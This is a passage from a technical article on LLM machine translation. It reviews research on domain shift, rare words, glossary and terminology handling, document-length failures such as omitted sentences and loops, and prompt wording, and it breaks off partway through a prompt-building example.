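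One medical sentence shows what goes wrong. It says that pipettes must be stored in the intact *Folienverpackung*, or foil packaging.

| Fine-tuned on | Where to store the pipettes |
|---|---|
| Medicine | in the intact foil pouch |
| All five domains | in the intact foil pouch |
| Law | in the intact sheet pack |
| IT | in the intact slide pack |
| Subtitles | in intact slide wraps |
| The Koran | in sterile packaging |

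*Folie* can mean a foil or a presentation slide, and the IT and subtitle models translated it as a slide. "Sterile packaging" is the most dangerous translation because it sounds professional. It adds sterility, which the German doesn't mention, and omits the requirement that the packaging be intact.

The medical model translated *Tatort* (crime scene) in a subtitle as "the scene of the accident", an example of how domain shift can lead to hallucination. The reference translation is also wrong. The German means that you can't help her except by examining the crime scene, but the reference reads "You can't do anything but help her by working the crime scene", so a correct translation would lose BLEU points.

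The 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on law, at 63.9 BLEU, but still lost quality outside its training domain. Size made more difference when the researchers trained one model on all five domains. On the Koran, the smaller all-domain model scored 1.7 BLEU points below the same-size model trained only on that domain. The larger all-domain model scored 0.3 points below its Koran-only counterpart and beat the single-domain models in the other four domains. With a large enough model, training on several domains together can work better than maintaining a separate model for each.

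Gaps of 40 points are unlikely with today's leading LLMs, but a system that ranks high on general texts may still get terms wrong. Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson (2025) tested English–Icelandic systems on official documents about the European Economic Area. To their surprise, the best system for terminology was an online service that had not scored very well on general texts.

### Are LLMs worse at rare words?

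Pang and colleagues concluded that LLMs struggle with rare words. They grouped the words in their German test text by frequency and measured how often each system translated the words in each group correctly. The encoder-decoder was trained on 10 million sentence pairs, the smaller Llama 2 model on 100,000 and the larger one on 10,000.

| Occurrences | Different words | Encoder-decoder | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
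|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50.2% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| 1 | 22 | 48.0% | 55.1% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 11 | 28.5% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| 3–4 | 28 | 42.0% | 35.3% | 26.3% |
| 5–8 | 22 | 34.1% | 37.0% | 23.2% |
| 9–16 | 46 | 62.6% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| 17–32 | 62 | 52.2% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| 2,000–3,999 | 380 | 60.3% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| 64,000 or more | 2,658 | 61.1% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

These frequencies probably come from the parallel training data. The paper says they are from the test corpus, but no test text of this size contains a word 64,000 times.

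The rarest bands contain too few words to rank the systems. Only 11 words occur twice, so each accounts for about 9 percentage points, and the encoder-decoder's lead over the smaller Llama 2 is equivalent to half a word. Pooling the 163 words with up to eight occurrences gives 44.8% for the encoder-decoder and 44.1% for the smaller Llama 2, but chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points in samples of that size. The smaller Llama 2 also left out slightly fewer of these words, 7.2% against 8.7%.

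I therefore see no good evidence here that the smaller LLM was worse at rare words. It roughly matched a competing system trained on 100 times as many sentence pairs, although the LLM had also been pretrained on a great deal of other text.

The larger Llama 2 model scored 35.0% on the pooled rare words and trailed the smaller one in every band up to 16 occurrences. Pang and colleagues suggest that stronger models favour frequent words more heavily. But the larger model had only a tenth of the smaller one's parallel data, so the comparison can't show that size was the cause.

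The result for common words is much more reliable. On the 2,658 most frequent words, the smaller Llama 2 led the encoder-decoder by 6 points and left out 4.6% of the words, compared with 12.1% for the encoder-decoder.

### How subwords split compounds and endings

Llama 2 failed to translate *blätterlos* ("leafless"), for example. The encoder-decoder wrote "leaflessly", which has the right meaning despite the wrong ending. A German reader who has never seen *blätterlos* can work it out from *Blätter* ("leaves") and *-los* ("-less"). A model may be able to do the same if its tokeniser splits the word between those parts. Byte-pair encoding splits words by frequency, however, so it might produce *bl*, *ätter* and *los*. The model would then have to recover the meaning from these fragments, including *los*, which is also a separate word meaning "loose".

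Splitting a compound into meaningful parts does not always help. *Folien* and *Verpackung* are sensible parts, but they don't show which kind of *Folie* the writer meant. *Mutterkuchen* splits into "mother" and "cake" but means "placenta". A model has to have learned such a term as a whole.

Endings cause a different problem, because a common noun can have many rare forms. A tokeniser trained mostly on English tends to break those forms into small pieces. Polish *krzywka* ("cam") becomes *krzywce* in some grammatical cases, and the two forms may share only their first piece. Turkish *motorlarda* ("in motors") adds a plural and a case ending to *motor*. A system therefore has to recognise an inflected term in the source and often give its translation an ending that no glossary lists.

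### One sentence, three glossary entries

Many clients want one particular term, even where several are correct. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) give the example of *pull request*, which Spanish-speaking software developers say in English. The translation *solicitud de extracción* is understandable, but it doesn't match what developers see on their screens.

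Suppose a German repair manual needs the sentence "Check both hoses, tighten the clamps and seal the joint", and the client supplies this glossary:

| English | Required German | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| hose | *Schlauch* | The plural is *Schläuche* |
| clamp | *Schelle* | A system may prefer *Klemme* |
| seal (noun) | *Dichtung* | The sentence uses the verb "to seal" |

A good translation is *Prüfen Sie beide Schläuche, ziehen Sie die Schellen fest und dichten Sie die Verbindung ab*. It inflects the first two terms and does not use the third entry.

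Constrained decoding changes the search so that the output must contain the required terms. The decoder groups partial translations by how many tokens of those terms they contain. At each step, it can extend a partial translation freely or add the next token of a required term, and it chooses the output only from translations that contain all the terms. Three terms of three tokens each produce ten groups, for zero to nine tokens, so a search that normally keeps 5 partial translations may have to keep 50.

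This method guarantees that the listed strings appear, even where they don't belong. It can produce the ungrammatical *beide Schlauch* ("both hose"), and it must include *Dichtung* somewhere, perhaps in an instruction to insert a seal. Liao and Melero say it reduces speed and fluency. It also requires control over decoding, which commercial LLM services seldom offer.

A glossary in the prompt works with any LLM that follows instructions. The model can write *Schläuche* and leave out *Dichtung*, but it can also ignore the client's glossary and write *Klemmen*. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, by Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues (2026), shows how often this happens. The organisers marked wrong terms in Turkish translations of scientific texts and gave LLMs an expert's hint for each. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced exactly the right correction 40% of the time, compared with 60%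 for people. In most of their errors, the models went back to a familiar term.

The test required terms to have the correct endings. For a "three-way handshake" between computers, the hint contained *tokalaşma*, but the sentence needed *tokalaşmasını*. A long glossary also adds to the cost of every request and, according to Liao and Melero, draws the model's attention towards entries that don't occur in the text.

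Retrieval selects only the relevant entries. If the program looks for whole words exactly as the glossary lists them, it misses "hoses" and "clamps" and finds only "seal", the one entry that doesn't apply. If it first reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, it finds all three. To exclude "seal", the program also has to recognise that the word is a verb here.

Terms can also appear under names that the glossary doesn't list. *TermJudge* (2026) uses ten English geoscience articles in which annotators marked every term. Only 27.7% of the occurrences matched a glossary entry as written, while 55.4% were variants of a concept's main term. Retrieving the wrong material also harms translation. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) reports that noisy retrieved context significantly affected even Claude Sonnet 4 when it translated idioms, and a test of other models on terminology showed a similar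 trend. Retrieval therefore saves tokens, but it needs good language tools and can introduce errors.

Post-editing corrects a finished translation. An editor asked to improve the style may replace *Schellen* with *Klemmen*, while one told to enforce the glossary may insert *Dichtung*. Liao and Melero found a less obvious case at WMT26, where the glossary gave "boot lid" and "trunk lid" the same Polish translation, *klapa bagażnika*. A translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" that follows the glossary therefore uses the same term twice. Their LLM editor replaced one of the two with another word, and the CometKiwi score rose by 0.13.

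They therefore accepted an edit only if it raised the CometKiwi score without lowering the document's term accuracy. This rule protects the glossary terms, but it can also preserve an absurd sentence. Post-editing also requires a second pass over the text.

Fine-tuning can teach a model the required terms. But a model trained on old manuals may keep writing *Klemme* after the client has switched to *Schelle*, so each change to the glossary could require more training. The alternative is to train the model to follow whatever glossary it receives, using examples that include glossary entries with the source text and translations that use those entries. If every entry in those examples applies, the model may learn to use every entry it receives, including *Dichtung* in our sentence.

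### Training on what the model gets wrong

Many training examples that include a glossary teach a model little, because it would have produced the required terms anyway. Liao and Melero used SalamandraTA, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, to translate their training texts without a glossary. It produced all the required terms in 47.5% of the examples. They discarded those and kept the rest, which they call hard examples.

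To test the idea, they trained separate models on 76,000 terminology examples each, varying only the share of hard examples. Term accuracy on WMT25 texts was 78.7% with no hard examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. The gain was largest for English–Russian, at 15.7 points, although the terminology data contained no Russian. The models had apparently learned to use the glossary as well as to memorise particular terms.

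The 11-point gain overstates the practical benefit, because few developers would choose to train only on easy examples. Training on hard examples beat training on a random sample, which is a fairer comparison, by 1.3 points. This advantage could be larger with easier data, because the random sample already contained many hard examples.

For the released model, Liao and Melero also reduced some of the glossary entries to dictionary forms while leaving the texts inflected, which trains the model to make changes such as *Schlauch* to *Schläuche*. In *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 4-billion-parameter LLMs on examples with required terms, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct terms and general quality.

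Fine-tuning on translations can weaken a model's other abilities. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning on Spanish–English data lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on general benchmarks by 11.0 points. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the loss to 1.7 points. This method adds a penalty to the translation loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{translation}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2.$$

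Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the original value of a parameter, $F_i$ estimates how much the model's earlier abilities depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty did not protect every earlier ability, since the model followed instructions about formality and grammatical gender only about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. Its ability to follow instructions to use a glossary may be just as vulnerable.

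### Finding terms and using them

WMT's 2025 terminology task included English–German, English–Spanish and English–Russian texts with a glossary for each sentence. The top system, built on OpenAI's o3, used 99.1% of the required terms. The findings paper was subtitled "Terminology is Useful Especially for Good MTs", which suggests that a glossary may not make up for a weak translation system.

For 2026, WMT made the task more realistic. Systems received documents of about 2,000 words and one glossary for a whole collection, so many entries did not apply to a given document. They translated each document once without a glossary, once with specialist terms, and once with ordinary words drawn at random from the texts. Comparing the last two conditions shows whether specialist terms help more than arbitrary hints. A second track replaced the glossary with sample translations, from which systems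 had to infer the terms.

The table gives first-track results with the specialist glossary. "Terms" is the percentage of required terms that a system used, ignoring differences in word endings.

| System | English–Polish terms | English–Polish chrF++ | Spanish–Basque terms | Spanish–Basque chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4 | 77.1 | 96.0 | 73.5 |
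| Cozy | 93.6 | 75.9 | 96.4 | 75.3 |
| TaT | 97.2 | 73.6 | 91.7 | 73.8 |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 93.2 | 75.9 | 95.2 | 73.3 |

The human reference translation scores 100 on chrF++ because the metric compares it with itself. In Polish, five of the eight systems with the highest average term success used the required terms more often than the human translator did, so a higher term score doesn't always mean a better translation. TaT had the highest Polish term score of the eight but the lowest chrF++ score.

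Term scores from different sources are also hard to compare. When Kocmi and colleagues tested Cohere's translation model, they counted a term as correct only if the prescribed form appeared in the output, so a correctly inflected term can count as an error.

The 2026 findings paper is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", according to the programme on Machine Translate. The high scores with a glossary fit that conclusion, as do the many term variants in *TermJudge*. Liao and Melero acknowledge that the model never receives the glossary entry if their search misses an inflected term.

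I think the subtitle is right about the average glossary entry, but less so about the entries that matter most. A model gets many terms right without help, which raises its success rate. SIGTURK's correction test included only terms that needed correcting and showed the models where those terms were. The best LLMs still scored only 40%, although strict scoring of Turkish endings caused some of the failures.

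### How a small model beat GPT-5.2

SIGTURK also set a task closer to ordinary post-editing. Systems received an English sentence, a terminology database and a Turkish translation with faulty terms, and had to find and correct those terms. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fine-tuned by the team New Mind AI scored 70.3 BLEU, and GPT-5.2 scored 64.8.

The small model had an advantage in training. New Mind AI used the task's development data, among other sources, while GPT-5.2 received instructions but no examples. The scoring also penalises unnecessary rewriting, because the references preserve most of the original translation. A fine-tuned model can learn from examples how little to change. Llama 4 Scout beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this task by 62.6 to 57.9, although it was much worse at detecting terms.

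The team Co-Text also beat GPT-5.2, using Llama 4 Scout without fine-tuning. It reached 69.4 BLEU by processing all the sentences of a paragraph together, up from 62.5 when it processed them one at a time. The wider context can show, for instance, whether "field" is a term from physics or farming. The small model's success is therefore good evidence that cheap models can handle a narrow editing task, but only weak evidence that they know Turkish terminology better than GPT-5.2.

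The organisers also conclude that rigid retrieval harms fluency. A system that imposed retrieved terms as hard constraints scored 36.4 BLEU, while one that reasoned about whether to apply each term scored 58.3. Gebeşce and colleagues attribute the difference to the method because both systems used Llama 4 Scout. But according to their own system description, the retrieval system used Mistral Large for this task. Co-Text scored about 13 points lower with Mistral Large than with Llama 4 Scout, so the choice of model could explain more than half the gap.

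### Preparing a useful glossary

A glossary can only help if its translations are better than the system's own. *Dynamic Terminology Integration for COVID-19 and other Emerging Domains* (2021) makes this point about WMT's first terminology task. Adding the supplied terms to its translation systems did not significantly change general quality, partly because the systems already handled the supposedly new subject well.

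A sensible first step is to translate a sample without a glossary and have a specialist mark the mistranslated terms. The glossary should contain those terms and any for which the client has chosen one of several correct translations. Each entry should give the part of speech, common variants and, where necessary, the context in which it applies. Entries for legal terms should also name the country, since German-speaking countries do not all use the same legal terms.

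For most users, the best starting point is a strong LLM with a short glossary in the prompt and an instruction to inflect terms and ignore entries that don't fit. If the glossary is too long for the prompt, a retrieval step should select the relevant entries by matching lemmas and known variants. A program can then list required terms that seem to be missing from the translation, but a person or a second model should check each case before changing it, because some omissions are correct. The same list helps keep terms consistent across a document.

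Anyone who fine-tunes a model instead should train it on hard examples and on glossary entries it has to ignore. Constrained decoding is best kept for strings that never change, such as part numbers and product names.

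## Long sentences and whole documents

Long sentences were a known weakness of neural translation in 2017, and *Salute the Classic* rated the problem as largely solved for LLMs. But people now give LLMs whole reports and chapters to translate. At that length, a translation can omit sentences, repeat itself or use different names for the same thing.

### From 60 tokens to 500 words

Koehn and Knowles sorted news sentences by length and scored the English–Spanish translations of each group. The phrase-based system was better than the neural system on sentences longer than 60 tokens. On sentences of 80 tokens or more, the neural system's output was much too short, with a length ratio of 0.859, at which BLEU's length penalty alone lowers the score by 15%.

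Phrase-based systems did not always outperform neural ones on long sentences. *Machine Translation at Booking.com* (2017) reports that quality peaked at 11 to 17 tokens and then declined, but that the neural system still outperformed the statistical one on longer sentences.

Pang and colleagues repeated the length test from German to English and extended it from single sentences to documents of up to 582 words. They compared Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 100,000 sentence pairs, with an encoder-decoder trained on 20 million. Llama 2 scored 0.7 BLEU points lower on sentences of fewer than 10 words but higher on longer ones. Beyond 100 words, the encoder-decoder's score collapsed to as low as 0.4 BLEU. Llama 2 scored 38.4 on documents of more than 500 words.

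The difference probably comes from Llama 2's pretraining on long texts, since both models learned to translate from single sentences. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens at a time, whereas an encoder-decoder trained only on sentence pairs has not been trained to continue past the first few dozen words.

An older experiment supports this explanation. In *Rethinking Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a dedicated translation model trained on sentences did badly on long passages, and one trained on documents did badly on short ones. A model trained on a mixture of lengths handled both, so the encoder-decoder design did not cause the failures.

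The 0.4 also exaggerates the practical gap, because anyone using a sentence-trained model would split the document first. Llama 2's advantage was that it didn't need the document split, but it still needed some translation data. On transcripts of TED talks, it scored 22.2 BLEU after fine-tuning on general instructions alone and 36.3 with the 100,000 sentence pairs added. GPT-4 scored 39.5.

### What a sentence needs from its neighbours

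Splitting a document discards information that a translator needs. Consider these two sentences:

> Anna saw that the clamp on the engine was loose. We all did, but it was still running, so nobody touched the clamp.

A good German version of the second sentence is *Das sahen wir alle, aber er lief noch, also fasste niemand die Schelle an*. Three of the English words depend on the first sentence for their translation. "Did" stands for "saw" (an ellipsis), and a system that fails to resolve this may write *Wir alle taten es* ("we all did it"). "It" is the engine, which is masculine in German (*der Motor*), so the pronoun has to be *er*. Without the first sentence, a system may use *es*, or *sie*, which would mean that the clamp was running. "Clamp" can be *Schelle* or *Klemme*, and a reader who finds both may look for two different parts.

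*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to translate text in larger units. Nine LLMs translated fiction from WMT24 in seven language pairs, working on one segment (20 to 50 words), one paragraph (about 200 words) or one document (up to about 2,048 words) at a time. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked errors, which the researchers converted into a score out of 100. The table shows five of the nine models.

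| Model | Segment | Paragraph | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.9 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9 | 60.7 | 64.8 |

All nine models did better with documents than with segments, and seven did best with documents. BLEU, which the researchers also used to detect large losses of content, changed by no more than 2.4 points, so the models were probably not dropping whole passages at this length.

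These scores depend on an LLM judge, and *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) found that such judges rank translations less accurately as the input grows. Tan and colleagues used the prompting method the paper recommends as a remedy. The scores also don't show how much of the gain came from translating pronouns, ellipsis or terms better, and how much came from smoother prose.

### Missing sentences, summaries and loops

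Longer inputs bring other failures. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had seven open LLMs translate a Chinese book into English in pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Their program, SEGALE, splits the source and the translation into sentences and matches them by meaning. It counts a source sentence without a match as an omission and an output sentence without one as an addition. It gives both the worst possible score, because they barely affect ordinary metrics.

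Most of the models got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because they omitted and added text. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM stopped translating and wrote a summary in English. Qwen2.5-72B was much steadier and improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens.

SEGALE probably undercounts omissions. When the researchers deleted 10% of the sentences from existing translations, it reported only 5.8% of sentences as unmatched. But the result covers a single book and models from 2024. Most could generate no more than 8,000 tokens, and EuroLLM only 4,000, so the longest pieces came close to their limits.

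Output limits still matter in 2026 because a translation is roughly as long as its source, and an LLM that accepts a million tokens may be able to write far fewer. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) studied a related task, matching classical texts with existing English translations, in which the model had to reproduce all the English. One request for a whole document used all 65,536 output tokens allowed.

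Small omissions are harder to notice than a summary in place of a full translation. *Enhancing Document-level Translation of Large Language Model via Translation Mixed-instructions* (2024) placed numbered markers between sentences so that a program could check whether every sentence was in the translation. Between 94% and 98% of the translated documents were complete. Most of the others were missing one or two sentences at the end, which a reader who checks only the opening would not notice.

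In the opposite failure, the model repeats the same words in a loop. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2FRC*, fine-tuned TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, on whole documents. The fine-tuned model's repetition rate on TED talks was 13.6%. A transformer tracks word order by receiving a position for every token, and a position that was rare in training can disturb its output, which partly explains the repetition. Shifting the positions by random amounts during training lowered the rate to 8.8%, and a more even spread of positions lowered it to 7.4%. Training and translating in chunks lowered it to 1.1%.

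### Four ways to translate a document

| Method | What the model receives | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document at once | The full text | Skipped sentences, merged paragraphs, summaries, loops |
| Separate chunks | One chunk | Drifting terms, wrong pronouns at the start of a chunk |
| Chunks with a running summary or glossary | One chunk and notes on the earlier text | A mistake in the notes spreads to later chunks, and anything the notes leave out can still drift |
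| Agents that draft and revise | Chunks, notes and the merged draft, at different stages | High cost, and revisions that improve the style but leave errors of meaning |

Splitting the text into chunks can greatly improve small models' translations. TowerInstruct's developers had tuned it on single sentences. Before any further training, it scored 6.5 BLEU on TED talks from English when given whole talks and 32.2 when given chunks. Qwen2.5-7B, a general LLM, improved less, from 25.9 to 30.0.

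The placement of the cuts matters less. The usual method fills each chunk with sentences up to a limit and leaves the remainder for the last one. With a limit of 512 tokens, a document of 1,100 tokens might become chunks of 512, 512 and 76. Wang, Lin and colleagues instead search for cuts that keep every chunk between 256 and 512 tokens, for example three chunks of about 367. An LLM judge scored models trained and tested on such chunks about 1 point higher on TED talks and web novels. On news articles from a source outside the training data, the two methods scored almost the same.

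Some of the paper's other gains look inflated. On TED talks translated into English, a fine-tuned TowerInstruct reached 67 BLEU, 17 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an LLM judge scored it almost 9 points lower than Gemini. Its BLEU score may be high because the training data contained some of the same talks.

### Keeping terms consistent

Wang, Lin and colleagues also measured whether a system translates a recurring word in the same way. For each word $w$ that recurs in the human reference, they find the matching words in the output and compute

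$$C(w)=\frac{\max_v \text{count}_w(v)}{K_w},$$

where $K_w$ is the number of matches and $\text{count}_w(v)$ is the number of times the system used the word $v$. If the reference has *Schelle* ten times and the system writes *Schelle* seven times and *Klemme* three times, the score is 0.7. Writing *Klemme* all ten times earns a perfect 1, so the measure rewards consistency even when the term is wrong.

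On web novels, average consistency over all such words rose from 80.1% with chunks of up to 256 tokens to 81.7% with chunks of 512 to 768. Giving the model the previous chunk as well lowered consistency by about 1 point at every chunk size, probably because the model received that chunk only in the source language. Its input included the earlier "clamp" but not the translation, *Schelle*. Models trained with access to the full document were the most consistent.

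Several agent systems keep a memory of earlier translations, which should fix this. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested two of these systems, DelTA and GRAFT, on 90 news articles in nine language pairs. Both used GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated each article directly in a single request.

| Method, with GPT-4.1-mini | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article at once | 44.7 | 89.8 |
| DelTA | 44.5 | 89.9 |
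| GRAFT | 44.8 | 89.7 |

The extra steps did not measurably change average quality. They could still have made a few important terms more consistent, which would hardly change either score. Agents may also be more useful on texts too long for one request.

Tan and colleagues had models revise their own document translations, either one segment at a time or all at once. When DeepSeek-V3 revised everything at once, it changed less than 2% of the text and gained at most 1.7 points, compared with up to 4.1 when it revised by segment. GPT-5.2 did about equally well both ways. Revision mainly improved fluency and hardly changed accuracy, so it is not a reliable way to restore a missing sentence.

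Developers are still building systems that translate whole documents. The WMT26 programme on Machine Translate lists AdaptiveMT, an "Agent Harness for Document-Level Translation", and STRA-MT, which is meant to provide "Deterministic Terminology Control" over documents.

### Thirty pages of a novel

Novels are hard for all of these methods because a character's voice has to stay consistent for hundreds of pages. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) first compared five set-ups on about the opening 8,000 words of 16 books. Six raters, most of whom co-wrote the study, chose the translation they liked best for each book.

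| Set-up | First choices |
|---|---|
| Agents (Claude Code and Codex) | 5 |
| Whole excerpt, then post-editing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 |
| Chunks, then post-editing of the whole, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Chunks, then post-editing of the whole, GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Whole excerpt, then post-editing, GPT-5.4 | 1 |

If all five methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time, so the vote gives no reason to prefer one over another.

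The researchers used the agents for their main study of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Claude Opus 4.6 read each excerpt and wrote guidelines on style and terms. GPT-5.4 translated chunks of about 1,000 tokens, and both models reviewed them. Chunks with major problems went back for revision. The agents then merged the chunks and checked the full draft for consistency. The translations averaged 7,676 words, compared with 7,623 for the published human ones, so they showed no sign of the large losses that SEGALE found.

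Fifteen avid readers compared the human and machine translations, with two readers for each book. After reading the whole excerpts, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which is not a statistically significant majority. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases, which is a significant majority. The quality of the machine translation also varied more within a book than that of the human translation, so a good first page was a less reliable guide to the rest. All the automatic metrics, including the LLM judges, ranked the machine translation above the human one.

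Thirty pages are still at most a tenth of a novel, so the study doesn't test whether a name or a running joke introduced in chapter 2 survives until chapter 30.

### Handling a long text

A strong current LLM can usually translate a text of up to about 2,000 words in one request. It is safer to split a longer text at paragraph or chapter boundaries and to include in each new request the end of the previous chunk in both languages and a list of names and terms already translated. A person should check that list early, before a wrong entry carries over into later chunks.

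Translations of any length need a separate check for completeness. Numbering the source paragraphs and asking the model to keep the numbers lets a program find missing or merged paragraphs. The program can also flag paragraphs that are unusually short for their source, which may have lost a sentence. A bilingual reader with little time should check those first, then the end of each chunk.

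## Prompts, and output that is not a translation

A dedicated translation model needs no instructions except, in some cases, a label for the target language. An LLM receives the source text inside a longer prompt and has to infer that the user wants a translation, where the source begins and ends, and what to leave out of the reply. It can therefore refuse, comment on the text, or answer a question it was supposed to translate, which earlier systems hardly ever did. Output in the wrong language is an older problem that multilingual dedicated models also had.

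### Six templates in 2023

*Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation* (Zhang, Haddow and Birch, 2023) compares six prompt templates on GLM-130B, a Chinese and English LLM without instruction tuning. The model translated Wikipedia text in all six directions between English, German and Chinese. The table shows the average COMET scores, with each template written out for German to English. The scores come from an older version of COMET that can give negative values, so they are not comparable with other COMET scores.

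| Template | On one line | With a line break after the source |
|---|---|---|
| German: [text] English: | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| German: [text] Translate to English: | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| German: [text] Translate from German to English: | −27.1 | −6.9 |
| [text] English: | −88.6 | −85.4 |
| [text] Translate to English: | −87.6 | −68.8 |
| [text] Translate from German to English: | −113.8 | −89.2 |

The three templates that label the source text did far better than the three that don't, and the most explicit instruction did worst. This makes sense for a model that only continues text. Web pages contain many lists of matching sentences labelled "German:" and "English:", but few bare sentences followed by a request to translate them.

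The language of the template mattered too. The best template's average fell from 38.8 to −26.2 when the researchers wrote it in German, and to 14.8 when they wrote it in Chinese, although the Chinese version did help with translation into Chinese.

### What examples add

Zhang and colleagues then placed sample translations in the prompt. The good examples came from professionally translated test collections, and the poor ones from sentence pairs that a program had matched on Wikipedia. The table gives BLEU first and COMET second, averaged over language pairs.

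| Examples in the prompt | Wikipedia text | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 / 33.9 | 20.4 / 18.0 |
| One poor example | 24.8 / 38.9 | 22.1 / 30.7 |
| One good example | 26.3 / 48.3 | 21.3 / 30.7 |
| Five good examples | 27.5 / 51.1 | 21.8 / 33.9 |

Most of the gain came from the first example. Part of this came from showing the model which script to use, rather than from better translation in the usual sense. Without examples, GLM-130B tended to write traditional Chinese characters mixed with garbled ones, while the references were in simplified Chinese.

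The quality of the example made a large difference on Wikipedia text but none on news, at least by COMET. The survey by Gain and colleagues cites research in which a single poor example severely degraded a translation. Averages can hide such cases, and GLM-130B's results varied widely with the choice of examples, with some sets of five beating sets of ten or twenty.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which examples would work. Length, similarity to the new sentence and the probability that the model assigned to the example all correlated with translation quality, but the correlations were mostly well below 0.5. Choosing the single example whose source and translation matched most closely in meaning raised COMET on Wikipedia text by only 1 point over a random choice. An example that worked well in one domain or language pair did not reliably work well in another.

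The two sentences in each example in a prompt do have to be translations of each other. In some classification tasks, an LLM does almost as well when the sample answers are random, but pairing unrelated sentences made GLM-130B translate worse. Examples made by back-translation worked almost as well as human translations, so someone with German manuals but no English originals could make examples by machine-translating the manuals into English.

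Examples also reduce the effect of the template. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) found that the template was crucial when Google's PaLM was given few examples and mattered less as their number grew. The researchers used five because more added little. *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2024) reports that most differences between templates disappeared with five examples, although a misplaced colon in two templates still lowered the scores.

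### What wording changes now

Today's assistants are instruction-tuned, and the clearest measured effect of prompt wording is now on the text they add around the translation. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had 12 open LLMs translate, without examples, 66,000 sentences from 22 language pairs. They prompted the models with the two language labels that had worked best in 2023, with a plain request to translate, and with a request that ended with "and only output the target text". A program flagged outputs that contained explanations or were in the wrong language. The table shows the percentage of flagged outputs for seven of the models.

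| Model | Language labels only | "Translate" | "Only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3 | 99.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.7 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.6 | 28.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6 | 69.5 | 7.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 16.6 | 31.7 | 3.7 |
| TowerPlus 72B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Gemma 3 almost always added something to its translations, but it rarely did when the prompt included a few extra words. The newer Qwen3 hardly needed the extra words, and neither did TowerPlus, whose developers had tuned it for translation.

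The last column probably overstates the remaining problem. Five of the seven models are between 3% and 4% despite being very different, which suggests the program flagged many of the same correct translations for each. It searched for words such as "explanation", which a good translation can contain. Some of the wrong-language counts also look doubtful. Gemma 3's rate was 31.8% under both looser prompts, which is exactly seven of the 22 language pairs. The program may have rejected every output in those pairs because a long English explanation took up more of the text than the translation.

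The experiment doesn't show whether changing the prompt's wording made the translations themselves better or worse. It also used only English prompts, as did Wu and colleagues for the University of Amsterdam's WMT26 system, so neither source shows whether the old preference for English templates still holds.

### Building a prompt

Suppose a company wants to translate an English repair manual into German. The prompt can start with the task and the languages:

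> Translate the text below from English into German, as used in Germany.

The prompt needs to name the target language exactly, including the variety and script if there is more than one. An exact name was enough to keep Gemini 2.5 Flash writing in Bodo rather than Hindi, but it did not keep many 2025 systems writing in Egyptian Arabic.

Next comes the audience, with any choice that English leaves open:

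> The readers are trained mechanics. Address them as "Sie".

German has a formal and an informal "you", and the source text doesn't show which one the company uses. LLMs can follow an instruction to use one or the other, though not reliably, as the test results below show. Many prompts also assign a role, which is harmless but gives the model no information about the text or its readers. For example, the prompt that Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash begins "You are a professional translator".

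The glossary follows:

> Use these terms, inflected as needed, and ignore any that do not fit: hose = Schlauch; clamp = Schelle; seal (noun) = Dichtung.

The evidence for a short glossary is good when its entries are terms the model would otherwise get wrong.

After that, the prompt can include about five sentence pairs from earlier manuals. This number comes from experiments with models from 2022 to 2024, most of which needed examples to understand the task. A current LLM doesn't need examples to understand the task, but they can still show it a house style that is hard to describe. They also help where a model is weak. *FilBench* (2025) found that examples improved poor results on Filipino tasks, including translation. The pairs should be good translations of the same kind of text, because the model may also imitate their faults.

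The last instruction sets the output format:

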